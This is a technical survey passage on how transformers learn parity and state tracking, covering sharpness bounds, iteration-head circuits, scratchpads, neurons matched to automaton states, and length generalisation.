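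Hahn and Rofin then argue that strong amplification is fragile. It requires the entries of a vector to be almost equal, and a random change to the weights makes them less so. Their variance rises, normalisation amplifies less, and the small differences between strings no longer reach the output. Hahn and Rofin measure this fragility as sharpness, the average squared change in the output when all the weights shift by a small amount in a random direction. For a network that answers −1 or +1, they prove that the sharpness on very long strings is at least as(f)/n, minus a term that shrinks exponentially with the width. The bound still holds as the size of the shift goes to zero.

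For parity, as(f)/n is 1. A network that always output 0, halfway between the two answers, would also have an average squared error of 1. On long enough strings, then, even a tiny random change to the weights raises the error about as much as replacing the network with one that always outputs 0.

Weight settings that compute parity on long strings take up very little of the space of possible settings, so random initial weights almost never land on one. Gradient descent also tends to favour flat regions, where small changes to the weights have little effect. Even if training came very close to a solution that worked at every length, the remaining error in the weights would make the answers wrong on long enough strings. Writing out intermediate steps avoids the problem because each new state depends only on the previous state and one bit, so its sensitivity is 2 regardless of the string's length.

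Hahn and Rofin tested these predictions on transformers without causal masking, each trained on strings of one fixed length between 4 and 30. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity, but was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose for three other tasks: computing the majority, the first bit, and the mean of the bits. With a scratchpad, sharpness on parity stayed low even at about 300 bits.

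They also followed training on 25-bit parity, averaging over 39 successful runs. The loss dropped suddenly to almost zero, and at the same moment the sharpness increased steeply and the amplification from normalisation jumped slightly. Later in training, weight decay shrank the weights while the amplification grew exponentially, which is the trade-off that the inequality predicts.

Hahn and Rofin also tested whether transformers tend to learn less sensitive functions when more than one function fits the training data. They picked random functions of 10 bits and trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings. The trained networks' outputs on all 1,024 strings formed a new function with lower average sensitivity than the original. Hahn and Rofin then trained fresh networks on the complete table of each function, and the networks trained on the new function had lower sharpness.

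This account explains why parity gets harder with length, but the theorem holds in the limit of very long strings and does not give the length at which the difficulty begins. At 100 bits, seven layers are still enough to compute parity by pairwise merging, whose heads can pick out single positions if their attention weights are large. The inequality allows this because C grows very quickly with those weights.

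Hahn and Rofin also leave open whether their results apply to causal transformers, which include the networks of Liu and colleagues and most language models. The theorem describes the solutions but not how training proceeds. A sharp solution may be hard to reach, but the proof does not show that gradient descent will miss it, and the sharpness measurements include only successful runs.

Every correct method for parity has the same sensitivity, so we cannot use the theorem to determine whether a network has learned counting or merging, or to predict that errors will depend on the number of ones. The tests by Liu and colleagues are more informative here. Sensitivity also explains little about why sparse parity is difficult, since its average sensitivity is only k, the number of relevant bits.

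### Probing for the states

Li and Cotterell looked for automaton states inside small transformer language models trained on three languages other than parity. They collected the outputs of all attention and MLP blocks at each position, then trained a linear classifier to predict the automaton's state from these outputs.

In two of the languages, the automaton never returns to a state it has left, and the classifier separated the states cleanly. In the third, the automaton returns to earlier states, and the activations for different states overlapped. The classifier first reduced the activations to two numbers so that they could be plotted, which might cause some of the overlap, but a nonlinear probe did not reach perfect accuracy either.

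The model for the third language still predicted a legal next symbol up to 98.3 per cent of the time. Some of those correct predictions did not require identifying the state, because a symbol that is legal in two states counts as correct in both.

The third language is only weak evidence that the states of the parity automaton overlap too. Both automata return to earlier states, but the third language involves no counting modulo a number. At the training lengths, the best networks of Liu and colleagues predict the parity state almost perfectly, and their output layer reads it linearly from the final activations, so those activations must separate "even" from "odd" in nearly all cases. A probe would be more informative in the middle layers, where it could help to show how the separation arises.

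Li and Cotterell found near-chance accuracy for parity in a separate experiment, which used one label for each whole string and no positional encodings. The best of 15 transformer runs got 52.1 per cent right and the average was 50.6 per cent, while LSTMs got 100 per cent. The training strings had at most 40 bits and all the test strings were longer, so these figures do not show whether the transformers had learned parity at the shorter lengths.

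### Current language models on similar tasks

StateBench, the benchmark introduced in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, has no plain parity task. Its closest problems update several variables with steps such as x ← x + 5 modulo some N, mixed with steps that overwrite a variable with a constant. With one variable, N = 2, increments of 0 or 1 and no overwriting, such a problem would be parity. Like parity, these problems are sensitive to small changes. In the median increment problem, 76 per cent of the steps contain a value that could affect the final result if changed, compared with 8 per cent when all steps overwrite.

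The clearest results for direct answers come from 275-million-parameter models trained from scratch for the benchmark. These models had to give the final values immediately after the last update. Training problems had 8 to 256 updates, and test problems had up to 64,000. On the increment problems, transformers did not stay accurate beyond the training lengths. Models with recurrent layers, with or without attention layers, remained perfect or nearly so.

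Other tests used openly available pretrained models, including the 7-billion-parameter transformer Olmo 3 and a version of it that mixes attention with recurrent layers. These models chose among five possible final states, in effect answering directly. None solved the increment problems reliably, and all stayed at chance on harder problems that swap variables, even for short sequences.

The strongest models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, had to generate the final state. They did well when updates only overwrote variables, but on increments and swaps their performance fell to chance once the problems reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The benchmark reports one score per model and does not separate immediate answers from answers given after written reasoning, so this drop does not show what the models can compute in a single pass.

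Even writing out every update would not guarantee success at such lengths. A model that made one mistake per 1,000 written steps on average would get through 1,000 updates without error only about 37 per cent of the time. In an increment problem, a mistake carries through to the end unless a later step overwrites the variable or another mistake cancels it.

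## Attention that fetches one bit and one state at each written step

A transformer that writes out the running parity has much less to do at each step than one that answers directly. To produce the state after t bits, it needs only the last state it wrote and bit t:

sₜ = sₜ₋₁ XOR xₜ, with s₀ = 0.

This is the transition function of the two-state automaton, with "even" written as 0 and "odd" as 1. In the scratchpad of Liu and colleagues, each state came directly after its bit, so both inputs were among the most recent tokens. If the states come after the whole input instead, the network must also locate and fetch the next bit.

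In *Iteration Head*, Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences of this second kind and found an attention mechanism that fetches the right bit. They call it an iteration head, although it consists of two heads in successive layers and relies on the MLP between them.

### How the circuit works

Each training sequence consists of a token that names the task, the bits x₁ to x_L, an end marker, the states s₁ to s_L and a token that ends the sequence. If the task token is at position 0, bit xₜ is at position t, the end marker is at L + 1 and state sₜ is at L + 1 + t. The network predicts sₜ at the preceding position, L + t, so the bit it needs, xₜ, is always L positions back. But L varies from string to string, so the network has to find the end of the input before it can fetch the bit.

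An attention head weights each position according to how well that position's key matches the current position's query. The key and query are vectors computed from the residual stream at their respective positions. A two-layer transformer can use such matches to produce sₜ in four steps.

1. The first head's query matches the key of the end marker, wherever the marker is. The head copies the marker's position, L + 1, into the current residual stream, which already contains the current position, L + t, and the current token, sₜ₋₁.
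2. The first MLP combines the two positions and obtains (L + t) − (L + 1) + 1 = t.
3. The second head turns this result into a query that matches the key of position t, and copies the bit xₜ from there.
4. The second MLP computes the new state from sₜ₋₁ and xₜ, and the unembedding converts it into the next token.

Attention thus supplies only the bit. The previous state is the current token, so its embedding is in the residual stream from the start. At the first step, the current token is the end marker instead of a state, and the second MLP has to treat it as the state 0.

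For the input 1011, L is 4 and the end marker is at position 5. The network then takes the following steps.

| Step t | Current token | Current position | Position fetched | Bit xₜ | Previous state | State written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | end marker | 5 | 5 − 5 + 1 = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 6 − 5 + 1 = 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 − 5 + 1 = 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 8 | 8 − 5 + 1 = 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

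The written states 1, 1, 0, 1 are the automaton's successive states "odd", "odd", "even", "odd". At position 9 the same subtraction gives 5, the position of the end marker, so the second head would fetch the marker. The network can use that as a signal to end the sequence.

### Finding the position

The network can do the subtraction in the second step by matching positions, without arithmetic. The networks learned one vector for each position and added it to the token's embedding. If the residual stream has enough dimensions, later layers can read the position and the token separately from this sum. The query that the network builds from the vectors for L + 1 and L + t only has to match the key that it builds from the vector for t. Strings of up to 32 bits give 528 combinations of L and t, and the network can learn the right match for each.

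This is easy in a high-dimensional space, which has room for many vectors that barely overlap. In fewer dimensions the vectors must form a special geometric pattern, which Cabannes and colleagues found their networks had trouble learning. When the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, the first head still found the end marker, but the second often missed its bit, and accuracy fell.

### The transition in two neurons

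Once the state and the bit are in the same residual stream, the remaining computation is tiny. Let q be the current state, x the bit and relu(z) the larger of z and 0. The new state is

q' = relu(q + x) − 2 relu(q + x − 1),

the same formula that combines two blocks in pairwise merging. It gives the right answer in all four cases.

| q | x | relu(q + x) | relu(q + x − 1) | q' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
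| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A linear function could not do this. For any linear function f, even with a constant added, f(0, 0) + f(1, 1) equals f(0, 1) + f(1, 0), but for XOR the first sum is 0 and the second is 2. One neuron is enough if the output layer also reads q + x directly from the residual stream, since only the correction −2 relu(q + x − 1) is nonlinear. A trained network may instead spread the transition over groups of neurons.

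Because q + x is never more than 2, these two neurons work for every length, unlike the MLP that reduces a count modulo 2. For other automata, the second MLP must be large enough to store the transition function, but the two heads can stay the same because they only fetch the current state and the next symbol.

### Evidence from trained networks

Cabannes and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer and vectors of 128 entries on random strings of 1 to 32 bits. The attention maps of a network trained on parity matched the circuit. For a 29-bit string, the first head attended to the end marker at position 30 from every later position, while the second head moved one bit along the input for each state written. The maps were practically the same for all strings of a given length, so the values of the bits and states affect what the heads copy but not where they attend.

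The networks learned short strings first, and their accuracy on longer ones rose later, in sudden steps. Accuracy on short strings is weak evidence of generalisation, because training covered most of the 256 possible 8-bit strings. But there are more than four billion 32-bit strings, so a network cannot have memorised all their answers.

The researchers also intervened on the attention maps, because the maps alone do not show whether the network needs these connections. When they replaced the learned maps with ideal ones, in which all other connections had a weight of zero, accuracy remained perfect, so the connections in the circuit are sufficient for these networks. They are also necessary, because accuracy fell almost to chance when the researchers removed either the first head's attention to the end marker or the second head's attention to position t.

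To find out where the transition takes place, the researchers trained a network to copy the input bit by bit. It had to fetch the right bit at each step but could ignore the previous output. They then froze all weights outside the second MLP and trained the network on parity. It reached 100 per cent accuracy in fewer than 20 passes through the training data.

The heads in this network were never trained on parity, yet retraining the second MLP was enough to make the network compute parity instead of copying. This worked because the previous state was already in the residual stream, even though copying does not require it. The second MLP can therefore hold the whole transition function, but a network trained on parity from the start may distribute it differently. In other settings, Cabannes and colleagues found that the transition function was spread across the second MLP, the unembedding,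 and the matrices that determine what the second head copies.

In another transfer test, networks first learned a task with eleven states, the numbers 0 to 10. The new state is sx + 1 modulo 11, where s is the old state and x the current symbol, so the order of the symbols matters. Starting from 0, 3 followed by 5 leads to state 6, while 5 followed by 3 leads to state 4. The networks learned this task faster than parity. They had formed an iteration head after 200 passes through its data, and they began using it on parity after fewer than 30 passes through the parity data. In total, they learned parity in under 300 passes, compared with about 1,000 for networks trained on parity alone.

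These figures are averages over 100 runs on strings of up to 16 bits. The likely explanation is that order-dependent tasks have fewer solutions, while parity allows several methods that can compete during training.

### Other ways to write the states

On the task with eleven states, two-layer networks that wrote out the states clearly outperformed one-layer networks and networks that answered directly. On parity, the result depended on network size. Cabannes and colleagues trained networks on parity for longer and split the short strings evenly between training and testing so that the two sets didn't overlap. With vectors of only 32 entries, networks that answered directly did better on strings of up to 32 bits than networks that wrote out the states. Adding up 32 bits was apparently easier for them than matching so many positions in so few dimensions. Larger networks that answered directly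 tended to overfit the training strings, while those that wrote out the states learned a method that worked on new strings.

One-layer networks also learned to write correct parity states, though they cannot contain an iteration head, in which a second attention head depends on the output of the first. Correct written states are therefore not enough to identify the mechanism.

Two-layer networks varied too. The researchers counted how often each head put more than half of its attention on the token the circuit predicts. The first head nearly always attended to the end marker, except when all the strings were very short. The second head was less consistent, especially in small networks. In some of them, the first head copied each bit to the position after it, so every position held two neighbouring bits. The second head then attended only to even positions, where it could find either bit,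 and this halved the number of positions it had to distinguish. In a network with three layers and two heads per layer, several heads shared the same lookup.

The circuit has two layers because it must find the end of the input. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, studied sparse parity on strings of a single length. Their networks wrote the running parity of the relevant bits in a fixed order, so each written position always required the bit at the same input position. A transformer with one layer and one head learned to attend mainly to that position at each step, and its MLP combined the bit with the current state.

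For strings of 100 bits, this small network learned the task with any number of relevant bits from 20 to 100, the last of which is full parity. Without written steps, the same network failed to learn the parity of four or more relevant bits within 10 million training strings. Wen and colleagues also prove, for a simplified transformer and a certain range of subset sizes, that training produces attention weights within 1/n⁸ of perfect focus on the required bit.

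Hahn and Rofin attribute the benefit of written steps to each step's low sensitivity. Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, explain it by degree instead. Any function of bits is a weighted sum of parities of subsets of the bits, and its degree is the size of the largest subset in the sum. The parity of T bits has degree T, but each written step computes only sₜ₋₁ XOR xₜ, which has degree 2.

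Lintilhac and Shaikh derive an upper bound on the error of an idealised learner that finds solutions with small weights and low sharpness. The bound grows linearly with T when the learner writes out T steps, and exponentially with T when it answers directly. Since both are upper bounds, they do not prove that answering directly must produce more errors. They apply to real training only if it behaves like the idealised learner.

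### Checking the criterion

The last written token serves as the state h. To meet the implementation criterion, the network must write the state that the transition function gives for each combination of state and bit, at every step and for every input length.

The attention maps make this requirement much easier to check. If only the previous state, the fetched bit, the length L and the step t affect the output, the more than eight billion strings of up to 32 bits produce only 2,048 different cases. Checking every case would then establish the criterion for all of the strings.

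But other information may reach the output, since the first layer also processes the input. At the input bits, the first head cannot attend to the end marker because it comes later, so it must put its weight on the task token or on the bits up to the current one. It could average the bits up to position t, and the first MLP could turn this average into their parity. The second head would then fetch this parity from position t, and the network could ignore the state it wrote before. From the end marker onwards, its attention maps would be identical to those of an iteration head.

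This is unlikely in the network transferred from copying, because copying does not require the first layer to compute parities and that layer's weights did not change afterwards. For networks trained on parity from the start, replacing the attention maps with ideal ones rules this out only if the replacement includes the first head's attention within the input.

A more direct test is to change a written state and let the network continue. For the input 1011, the states are 1, 1, 0, 1. If the experimenter changes the second state to 0, a network that uses the written state should continue with 1, 0, as the automaton does. A network that computes every parity afresh from the input would still continue with 0, 1.

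In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) ran this kind of test on two other tasks, multiplying four-digit numbers and finding the path with the largest sum through a grid. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to write out its intermediate results, then replaced one of those results with a random number. In many cases, the later steps and the answer changed exactly as they would in a program. For example, when they changed a carry from 2 to 4 in 8493 × 7, the model wrote 59471 instead of 59451.

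The intervention worked less often for multiplication than for the grid task. The most common failure was a shortcut on easy steps. When multiplying by 1, the model copied the other number and ignored the altered carry. Zhu and colleagues therefore conclude that models use written values much like program variables but may leave some unused. A correct multiplication by 1 never needs a carry, so the shortcut causes no errors in normal use. Parity has no steps that allow such a shortcut, because each new state depends on the previous one whichever bit comes next. A network can bypass the written state only by computing the parity of the earlier bits another way.

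Cabannes and colleagues tested their networks only on the lengths used in training, up to 32 bits. The longest training sequences had 67 tokens, so the network has no trained vectors for later positions. On a much longer string it would probably fetch the wrong bit, even though its transition function would still be correct. The scratchpad networks of Liu and colleagues stayed accurate on longer strings when a bias towards recent tokens made the lookup easy, which also suggests that the lookup is the weak part. The evidence therefore supports the claim that Cabannes and colleagues' networks implement the parity automaton on strings of up to 32 bits, though they may bypass the written state.

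### Memory in the text

An iteration head stores the automaton's current state in the written token, not in the weights. The two heads and the first MLP fetch the next bit, and the second MLP applies the transition function. Cabannes and colleagues regard this reliance on written tokens as a limitation of transformers, because every state needs a token to represent it. That requirement is trivial to meet for parity, but for more complex tasks they would find it more natural to keep the state inside the model as a vector.

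Training can also move intermediate results from the text into the layers. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports an experiment with a simplified four-layer transformer on sparse parity, with 16 relevant bits out of 30. The written steps formed a tree, each giving the combined parity of two smaller groups of bits. Training began with all the steps visible, then repeatedly replaced half of the remaining steps with padding. The loss jumped after each replacement and soon returned almost to zero.

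By the end, the network had no written intermediate results left to read and still gave the right parity for every validation string. At each layer, it attended to the two smaller groups that the layer had to combine. It merged the relevant bits pairwise and held the intermediate results as activations.

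## Groups of neurons that stand for states

After attention fetches the next bit and the last state, an MLP applies the transition function. For parity, this function has only four entries, and two neurons can compute it. Zhang and colleagues studied automata with 60 states, whose transition functions have 3,600 entries, and looked for the neurons that hold the transition function. They matched most neurons in the last MLP to particular states and concluded that the network contains an automaton.

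The paper illustrates the idea with a drawing of a parity network in which one set of neurons is active for "even" and a separate set for "odd". All its measurements, including those in the appendices, come from the larger automata, so it is an open question whether a trained parity network has such sets.

### The task and the networks

In each problem, the network receives group elements m₁ to mₙ followed by a colon, then outputs the running products q₁ to qₙ. The three groups have 60 elements each. Z₆₀ consists of the numbers 0 to 59 under addition modulo 60. A₅ consists of the even permutations of five objects, which are those that an even number of swaps can produce. A₄ × Z₅ combines the even permutations of four objects with addition modulo 5.

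Each of the 60 elements can be an input or a state, which gives 60 × 60 = 3,600 pairs of an input and a previous state. Exactly 60 of these pairs lead to each state. In Z₆₀, for instance, the network must write 7 after input 0 and state 7, input 1 and state 6, and so on up to input 59 and state 8. Z₆₀ is the group closest to parity, because the running total is odd exactly when the number of odd inputs so far is odd. A network that always gets the total right therefore also gets the parity of that number right.

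Zhang and colleagues first compared one-layer networks of different architectures, training each on a million sequences of a single length. LSTMs learned all three groups at every length up to 100, and so did transformers that wrote out the states, but transformers that answered directly failed on longer sequences. Adding layers did not fix this for A₅. In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) trained four-layer transformers to give the running product directly, and beyond a short prefix their accuracy was no better than guessing among the 60 elements.

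Another question was whether the networks relied on familiar combinations of inputs. Each training sequence drew its elements from only one part of the group, such as the numbers below 30 in Z₆₀, and the test sequences mixed elements from all parts. The transformers with written states remained perfect, but the LSTMs did not. The transformers' result rules out shortcuts that depend on seeing similar input sequences in training. This test has no useful equivalent for parity, because the parts would be {0} and {1} and the training strings would contain only zeros or only ones.

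To study the mechanism, the researchers trained GPT2-small on A₅ problems with 2 to 20 elements until it reached 99 per cent accuracy. GPT2-small is a transformer with 12 layers, each with 12 heads and an MLP of 3,072 neurons. The MLPs are numbered MLP0 to MLP11.

### The first and last MLPs

Zhang and colleagues used activation patching to find the components that matter, copying the output of one MLP or one head from a prompt whose next state is q′ into the run on a prompt whose next state is q. If P is a probability before the patch and P* the same probability afterwards, the effect of the patch is

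IE = ½ · [(P*(q′) − P(q′)) / P(q′) + (P(q) − P*(q)) / P*(q)].

Suppose a patch raises the probability of q′ from 0.05 to 0.6 and lowers that of q from 0.9 to 0.3. The two terms are 11 and 2, so the effect is their average, 6.5. A patch that changes neither probability has an effect of 0.

Because the first term divides by P(q′), this measure can exaggerate small changes. A confident network may give q′ a probability of only 0.0001. If a patch raises it to 0.01 and barely changes P(q), the score is about 50, even though the network still writes q. A high score therefore shows that a component has some influence, but it is a poor guide to how much the component contributes to the answer.

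At every step i, MLP0 at the position of the input mᵢ and the late MLPs at the last position, where the network predicts the next state, had the largest effects. MLP0 mainly puts the input token into a form that later layers can use. Individual attention heads had little effect, but the network needs attention to give the last position access to mᵢ.

The attention maps show two possible routes for this information. Some heads attend directly from the last position to mᵢ. Others move information from all the inputs to the colon, and the last position then attends to the colon. When Zhang and colleagues blocked the direct route, the accuracy of a probe for mᵢ at the last position fell from above 0.9 to almost 0. They suggest that the direct route helps other heads pick out mᵢ from the mixture at the colon. The result also fits a simpler explanation, in which the direct route delivers mᵢ by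 itself and the colon contributes little.

The logit lens measures how much each MLP raises the logit of the correct next state. Nearly all of the increase came from the last three MLPs, and MLP11 alone contributed 72 per cent on average. An earlier layer could still help compute the next state in a form that the lens misses.

### Matching neurons to states

To match a neuron to a state, Zhang and colleagues used the following procedure.

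1. Record the neuron's activation for each of the 3,600 pairs of an input and a previous state.
2. Multiply each activation by the logit that the neuron's output vector gives to the pair's correct next state.
3. Select the 60 pairs with the highest products.
4. Compare this selection with the 60 pairs that lead to each state, and match the neuron to a state if the F1 score is at least 0.2.

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Since each set contains 60 pairs, the score equals the fraction of its pairs that also appear in the other set, so a score of 0.2 means the sets share 12 pairs.

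| MLP | Neurons matched to a state |
|---|---|
| MLP9 | 38.7% |
| MLP10 | 79.6% |
| MLP11 | 90.0% |

About 15.5 per cent of the neurons in MLP11, or some 480, had a perfect score, meaning that their selected pairs were exactly those that lead to a single state. The 90 per cent figure is much weaker evidence because it includes neurons that share only a fifth of their pairs with the state.

A random set of 60 pairs would have an average F1 score of 1/60, or 0.017, for any given state. A neuron only has to match one of the 60 states, though, and a random set would typically share about four pairs with the state that fits it best, for a score of about 0.07. The threshold of 0.2 is well above both scores.

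The second step of the procedure is a bigger concern, because a high score does not by itself show that a neuron is active only for one state. The logit depends only on the next state, so the procedure multiplies the activations for all 60 pairs that lead to the same state by the same number. If a neuron had the same positive activation for every pair and an output vector that favours one state, its highest products would be for exactly the 60 pairs that lead to that state. It would get a perfect score, although its activation carries no information about the input. Such a neuron would be useless for tracking states, and the trained network may not have any.

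Zhang and colleagues also checked which neurons were most active as the network wrote a given state. On average, 79.7 per cent of the K most active neurons in MLP11 were matched to that state, but they made up only 25.3 per cent of all the neurons matched to it. The researchers take this as a sign that the network uses different neurons for the same state at different steps. The choice of K could also be a reason the second percentage is low. If the matched neurons are divided evenly among the states, each state has about 46, and the two percentages then imply that K was about 15. With that K, the second percentage could not be higher than about 33 per cent.

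### Compression and distinction

An automaton treats all histories that lead to the same state alike and keeps histories that lead to different states apart. Zhang and colleagues turn these two properties into measures of overlap. Let N(p) be the set of neurons that are active on prompt p. For two prompts p and p′ with the same next state,

compression = |N(p) ∩ N(p′)| / |N(p) ∪ N(p′)|,

which is the number of neurons active on both prompts divided by the number active on at least one. For two prompts with different next states, distinction is 1 minus the same ratio. Both measures are 1 if each state has its own fixed set of neurons and no two sets overlap.

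Here is an invented parity network with six neurons.

| Bit | Previous state | Next state | Active neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | even | even | 1, 2, 3 |
| 1 | odd | even | 1, 2, 4 |
| 1 | even | odd | 4, 5, 6 |
| 0 | odd | odd | 4, 5, 6 |

The two prompts that lead to "even" share neurons 1 and 2, out of four neurons in their combined sets, so their compression is 2/4 = 0.5. The two that lead to "odd" have identical sets, so their compression is 1, and the average is 0.75. Distinction is calculated for each of the four pairings of an "even" row with an "odd" row. The first "even" row shares no neurons with either "odd" row, so both distinctions are 1. The second shares only neuron 4 with each "odd" row, out of five neurons in the combined sets, so both distinctions are 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. The average distinction is 0.9.

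The average score was 0.991 on A₅, 0.992 on A₄ × Z₅ and 0.997 on Z₆₀. The researchers found the same structure in GPT2-large, which has about six times as many parameters.

An average over all pairs of prompts barely reflects compression. With 60 states, only about one pair in 60 shares a next state, so a network with perfect distinction and a compression of just 0.46 would still average 0.991. Perfect distinction is easy to achieve when few neurons are active, because two random sets of 15 neurons out of 3,072 rarely overlap. But Zhang and colleagues describe the score as close to 1 for every combination of prompts, which would mean compression was also high.

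A network can also implement an automaton perfectly and still score badly on compression. For example, the two neurons relu(q + x) and relu(q + x − 1) are enough to compute parity. Neither is active when the bit is 0 and the state is "even", and both are active when the bit is 1 and the state is "odd". These two cases lead to the same state but share no active neurons, so their compression is 0.

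In *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) prove that, when a one-layer transformer is trained on tasks like Z₆₀, its MLP learns a separate neuron for every pair of an input and a state. For parity, that would mean four neurons, one for each pair of input bit and state. Distinction would be 1 and compression 0, and the transition function would still be correct. High compression is therefore a finding about how GPT2-small arranges the computation, and an automaton does not require it.

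The location of the neurons also limits what the scores show. MLP11 comes directly before the output, after MLP9 and MLP10 have already raised the logit of the next state, so some of its neurons may just be responding to a state that earlier layers have computed. Zhang and colleagues patched entire MLPs and heads but did not swap the neurons of one state for those of another to see whether the written state changed.

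Zhang and Li ran a swap of this kind on recurrent networks trained on A₅. In one network, three dimensions of the hidden vector encoded which of 20 sets of three group elements contained the current product. They copied these dimensions from one run into another, then gave both runs the same inputs. The second run's later outputs followed the copied set, so the network was using it to track the state.

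### Skipped and wrong states

Zhang and colleagues call the automata in their networks robust, based partly on two tests in which the written states were incomplete or wrong.

In the first, they trained a network on text that randomly left out intermediate states. Probes at the last position could then read the next three states, with later states appearing in deeper layers. When the researchers suppressed the next state, the probe for the state after it dropped almost to zero. The network apparently computes the skipped states one after another in successive layers. This is the layer-by-layer method that Liu and colleagues mention, so it can only bridge short gaps.

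In the other test, the researchers replaced a written state with a wrong one. The network still predicted the next state almost perfectly when they replaced an earlier state, but its accuracy fell to 0.017 when they replaced the most recent one.

This drop shows that the network depends on the last written state. An automaton should produce the same drop. Because every group element has an inverse, two different states can never lead to the same next state under the same input, so an automaton that reads a wrong state must write another wrong one. But random guessing would also give an accuracy of 0.017, or 1/60. Counting how often the network writes the state that follows from the wrong one would distinguish the two explanations.

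Accuracy in this test rose to 0.896 after the network trained on text with wrong previous states. To answer correctly, the network needs another source for the true previous state. It has one at the position before the last, where it predicted the true state qᵢ₋₁, because replacing the written token afterwards does not change the activations there. Probes could read the wrong state at the last position until the final layer, where they found the correct next state with an accuracy of 0.943. Blocking the final layer's attention to the position before the last reduced this accuracy from above 0.9 to almost 0, but made little difference in a network trained without wrong states.

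The retrained network thus keeps a second copy of the state in its activations and uses it when the written token is unreliable. Zhang and colleagues see this as evidence that the automaton is resilient, but a two-state or 60-state automaton has no such backup and cannot recover from a wrong state. In both tests, the network became robust by learning, from training data that contained the disturbance, to do something its original mechanism did not.

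### Longer sequences

The networks did much worse on sequences longer than those in training. For this test, Zhang and colleagues removed the positional encodings, because *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) had found that transformers without them generalise best to longer inputs. With absolute or relative encodings, the networks hardly generalised. The table gives the fraction of sequences in which the networks wrote every state correctly, after training on sequences of up to 20 elements.

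| Elements | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with written states | 0.99 | 0.983 | 0.868 | 0.527 | 0.24 | 0.088 | 0 |
| LSTM | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If errors were equally likely at every step, the transformer would still get about 97 per cent of steps right with 23 elements and 91 per cent with 25. But an automaton works at any length, and this network begins to fail two elements beyond its training range. The earlier claim that transformers with written states can handle sequences of arbitrary length only means that they can learn any tested length when trained on it.

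### Lookup or transition

The failure could come from the transition function or from the lookup, in which attention fetches mᵢ and the previous state. The architecture suggests that the lookup is at fault. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024) observe in *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* that the embedding and the MLPs of such a transformer give the same output for the same input at every position. Only attention depends on the length. If attention delivered the same vector at step 25 as at step 5, the MLPs would write the same next state.

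The lookup is also hard in this task. The inputs have no labels, and the same element can occur several times, so the network has to count the states it has written and find the input with the matching number. Without positional encodings, it must derive positions from indirect signals. For example, a head that averages over all tokens so far can give a marker on the first token a weight of 1/20 at position 20 and 1/21 at position 21, a difference of only 0.0024.

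The lookup is easier in the task Huang and colleagues used, because every input names the variables it connects, as in "x₃ = x₂ + 4". After writing the value of x₂, the network can search for the input that mentions x₂, regardless of its position. Their one-layer transformer had no positional encodings and was trained on problems with five steps of addition modulo 6, yet it was almost perfect on problems with up to 160 steps. When they shuffled the inputs, the network still attended to the right ones.

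In their proof, the MLP trains on one-step problems and then stays fixed while attention trains on two-step problems. The resulting network solves much longer problems, so a transition function learned from single steps is enough for those too. Attention limits how long the problems can be, because it gradually spreads to irrelevant inputs as their number grows.

Parity may be a less favourable case than this result suggests. If attention lands on the wrong input, the answer can still be right by chance, which makes training less likely to correct the attention. Huang and colleagues use this to explain why their network generalised less well when tracking one object through permutations of five than when adding modulo 6. But a random input would give the right answer one time in five on the first task and one time in six on the second, so chance alone hardly accounts for the difference. For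 parity, a random input would give the right answer half the time. Huang and colleagues describe parity as a special case of their framework, but their theorem assumes that the number of states grows with the vocabulary.

Results from a language model fit the same explanation. Wang and colleagues trained a 1.1-billion-parameter transformer without positional encodings on text of 2,048 tokens. Its predictions got worse beyond about 2,400 tokens, the same length at which its attention began to spread over more tokens. Multiplying all attention scores by 1.2, which makes attention more selective, extended the range to over 4,000 tokens without changing the weights. The MLPs could evidently already handle the longer texts.

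Zhang and colleagues found that once the number of steps exceeded the training range, the most active neurons in MLP11 were much less often the ones matched to the correct state. This could happen because the MLP received the wrong input or because it processed the right input wrongly, and their measurements do not show which. On sequences only slightly longer than those in training, the match improved again during the last few steps. The researchers conclude that activating the right neurons may not be the main limitation. Another possible explanation for the improvement is that the last inputs, which are next to the colon, are easier to find than those in the middle.

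The evidence therefore suggests, indirectly, that the errors come from the lookup. Attention could also fetch the right element but mix in so much of the others that the MLP no longer recognises it. A more tolerant MLP would then help as well. An experimenter could force attention onto the correct input and the last written state in a 25-element problem. If the errors disappeared, the transition function would be intact. A further test could check whether each wrong state is the one that a neighbouring input would have produced.

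## Parity as one part of tracking permutations

Parity is also part of harder tasks, such as tracking several objects that change places, where the parity of the current arrangement is one part of the state. Some transformers compute the parity first and the rest of the state later, and others compute only the parity when sequences are long. All of them answer in a single pass, without writing out intermediate states.

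### Permutations and swaps

A permutation rearranges a fixed set of objects. The permutations of n objects form a group called Sₙ, which has 6 members for three objects, 24 for four and 120 for five. A permutation is even if an even number of swaps produces it, and odd otherwise. Different series of swaps can produce the same permutation, but their lengths are either all even or all odd. With three objects, the three single swaps are odd, while doing nothing and the two rotations, which take two swaps each, are even. The even permutations also form a group, called Aₙ.

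When one permutation follows another, the numbers of swaps add up. The running product sₜ = a₁a₂…aₜ, in which a₁ comes first, therefore has the parity

ε(sₜ) = ε(a₁) + ε(a₂) + … + ε(aₜ) modulo 2,

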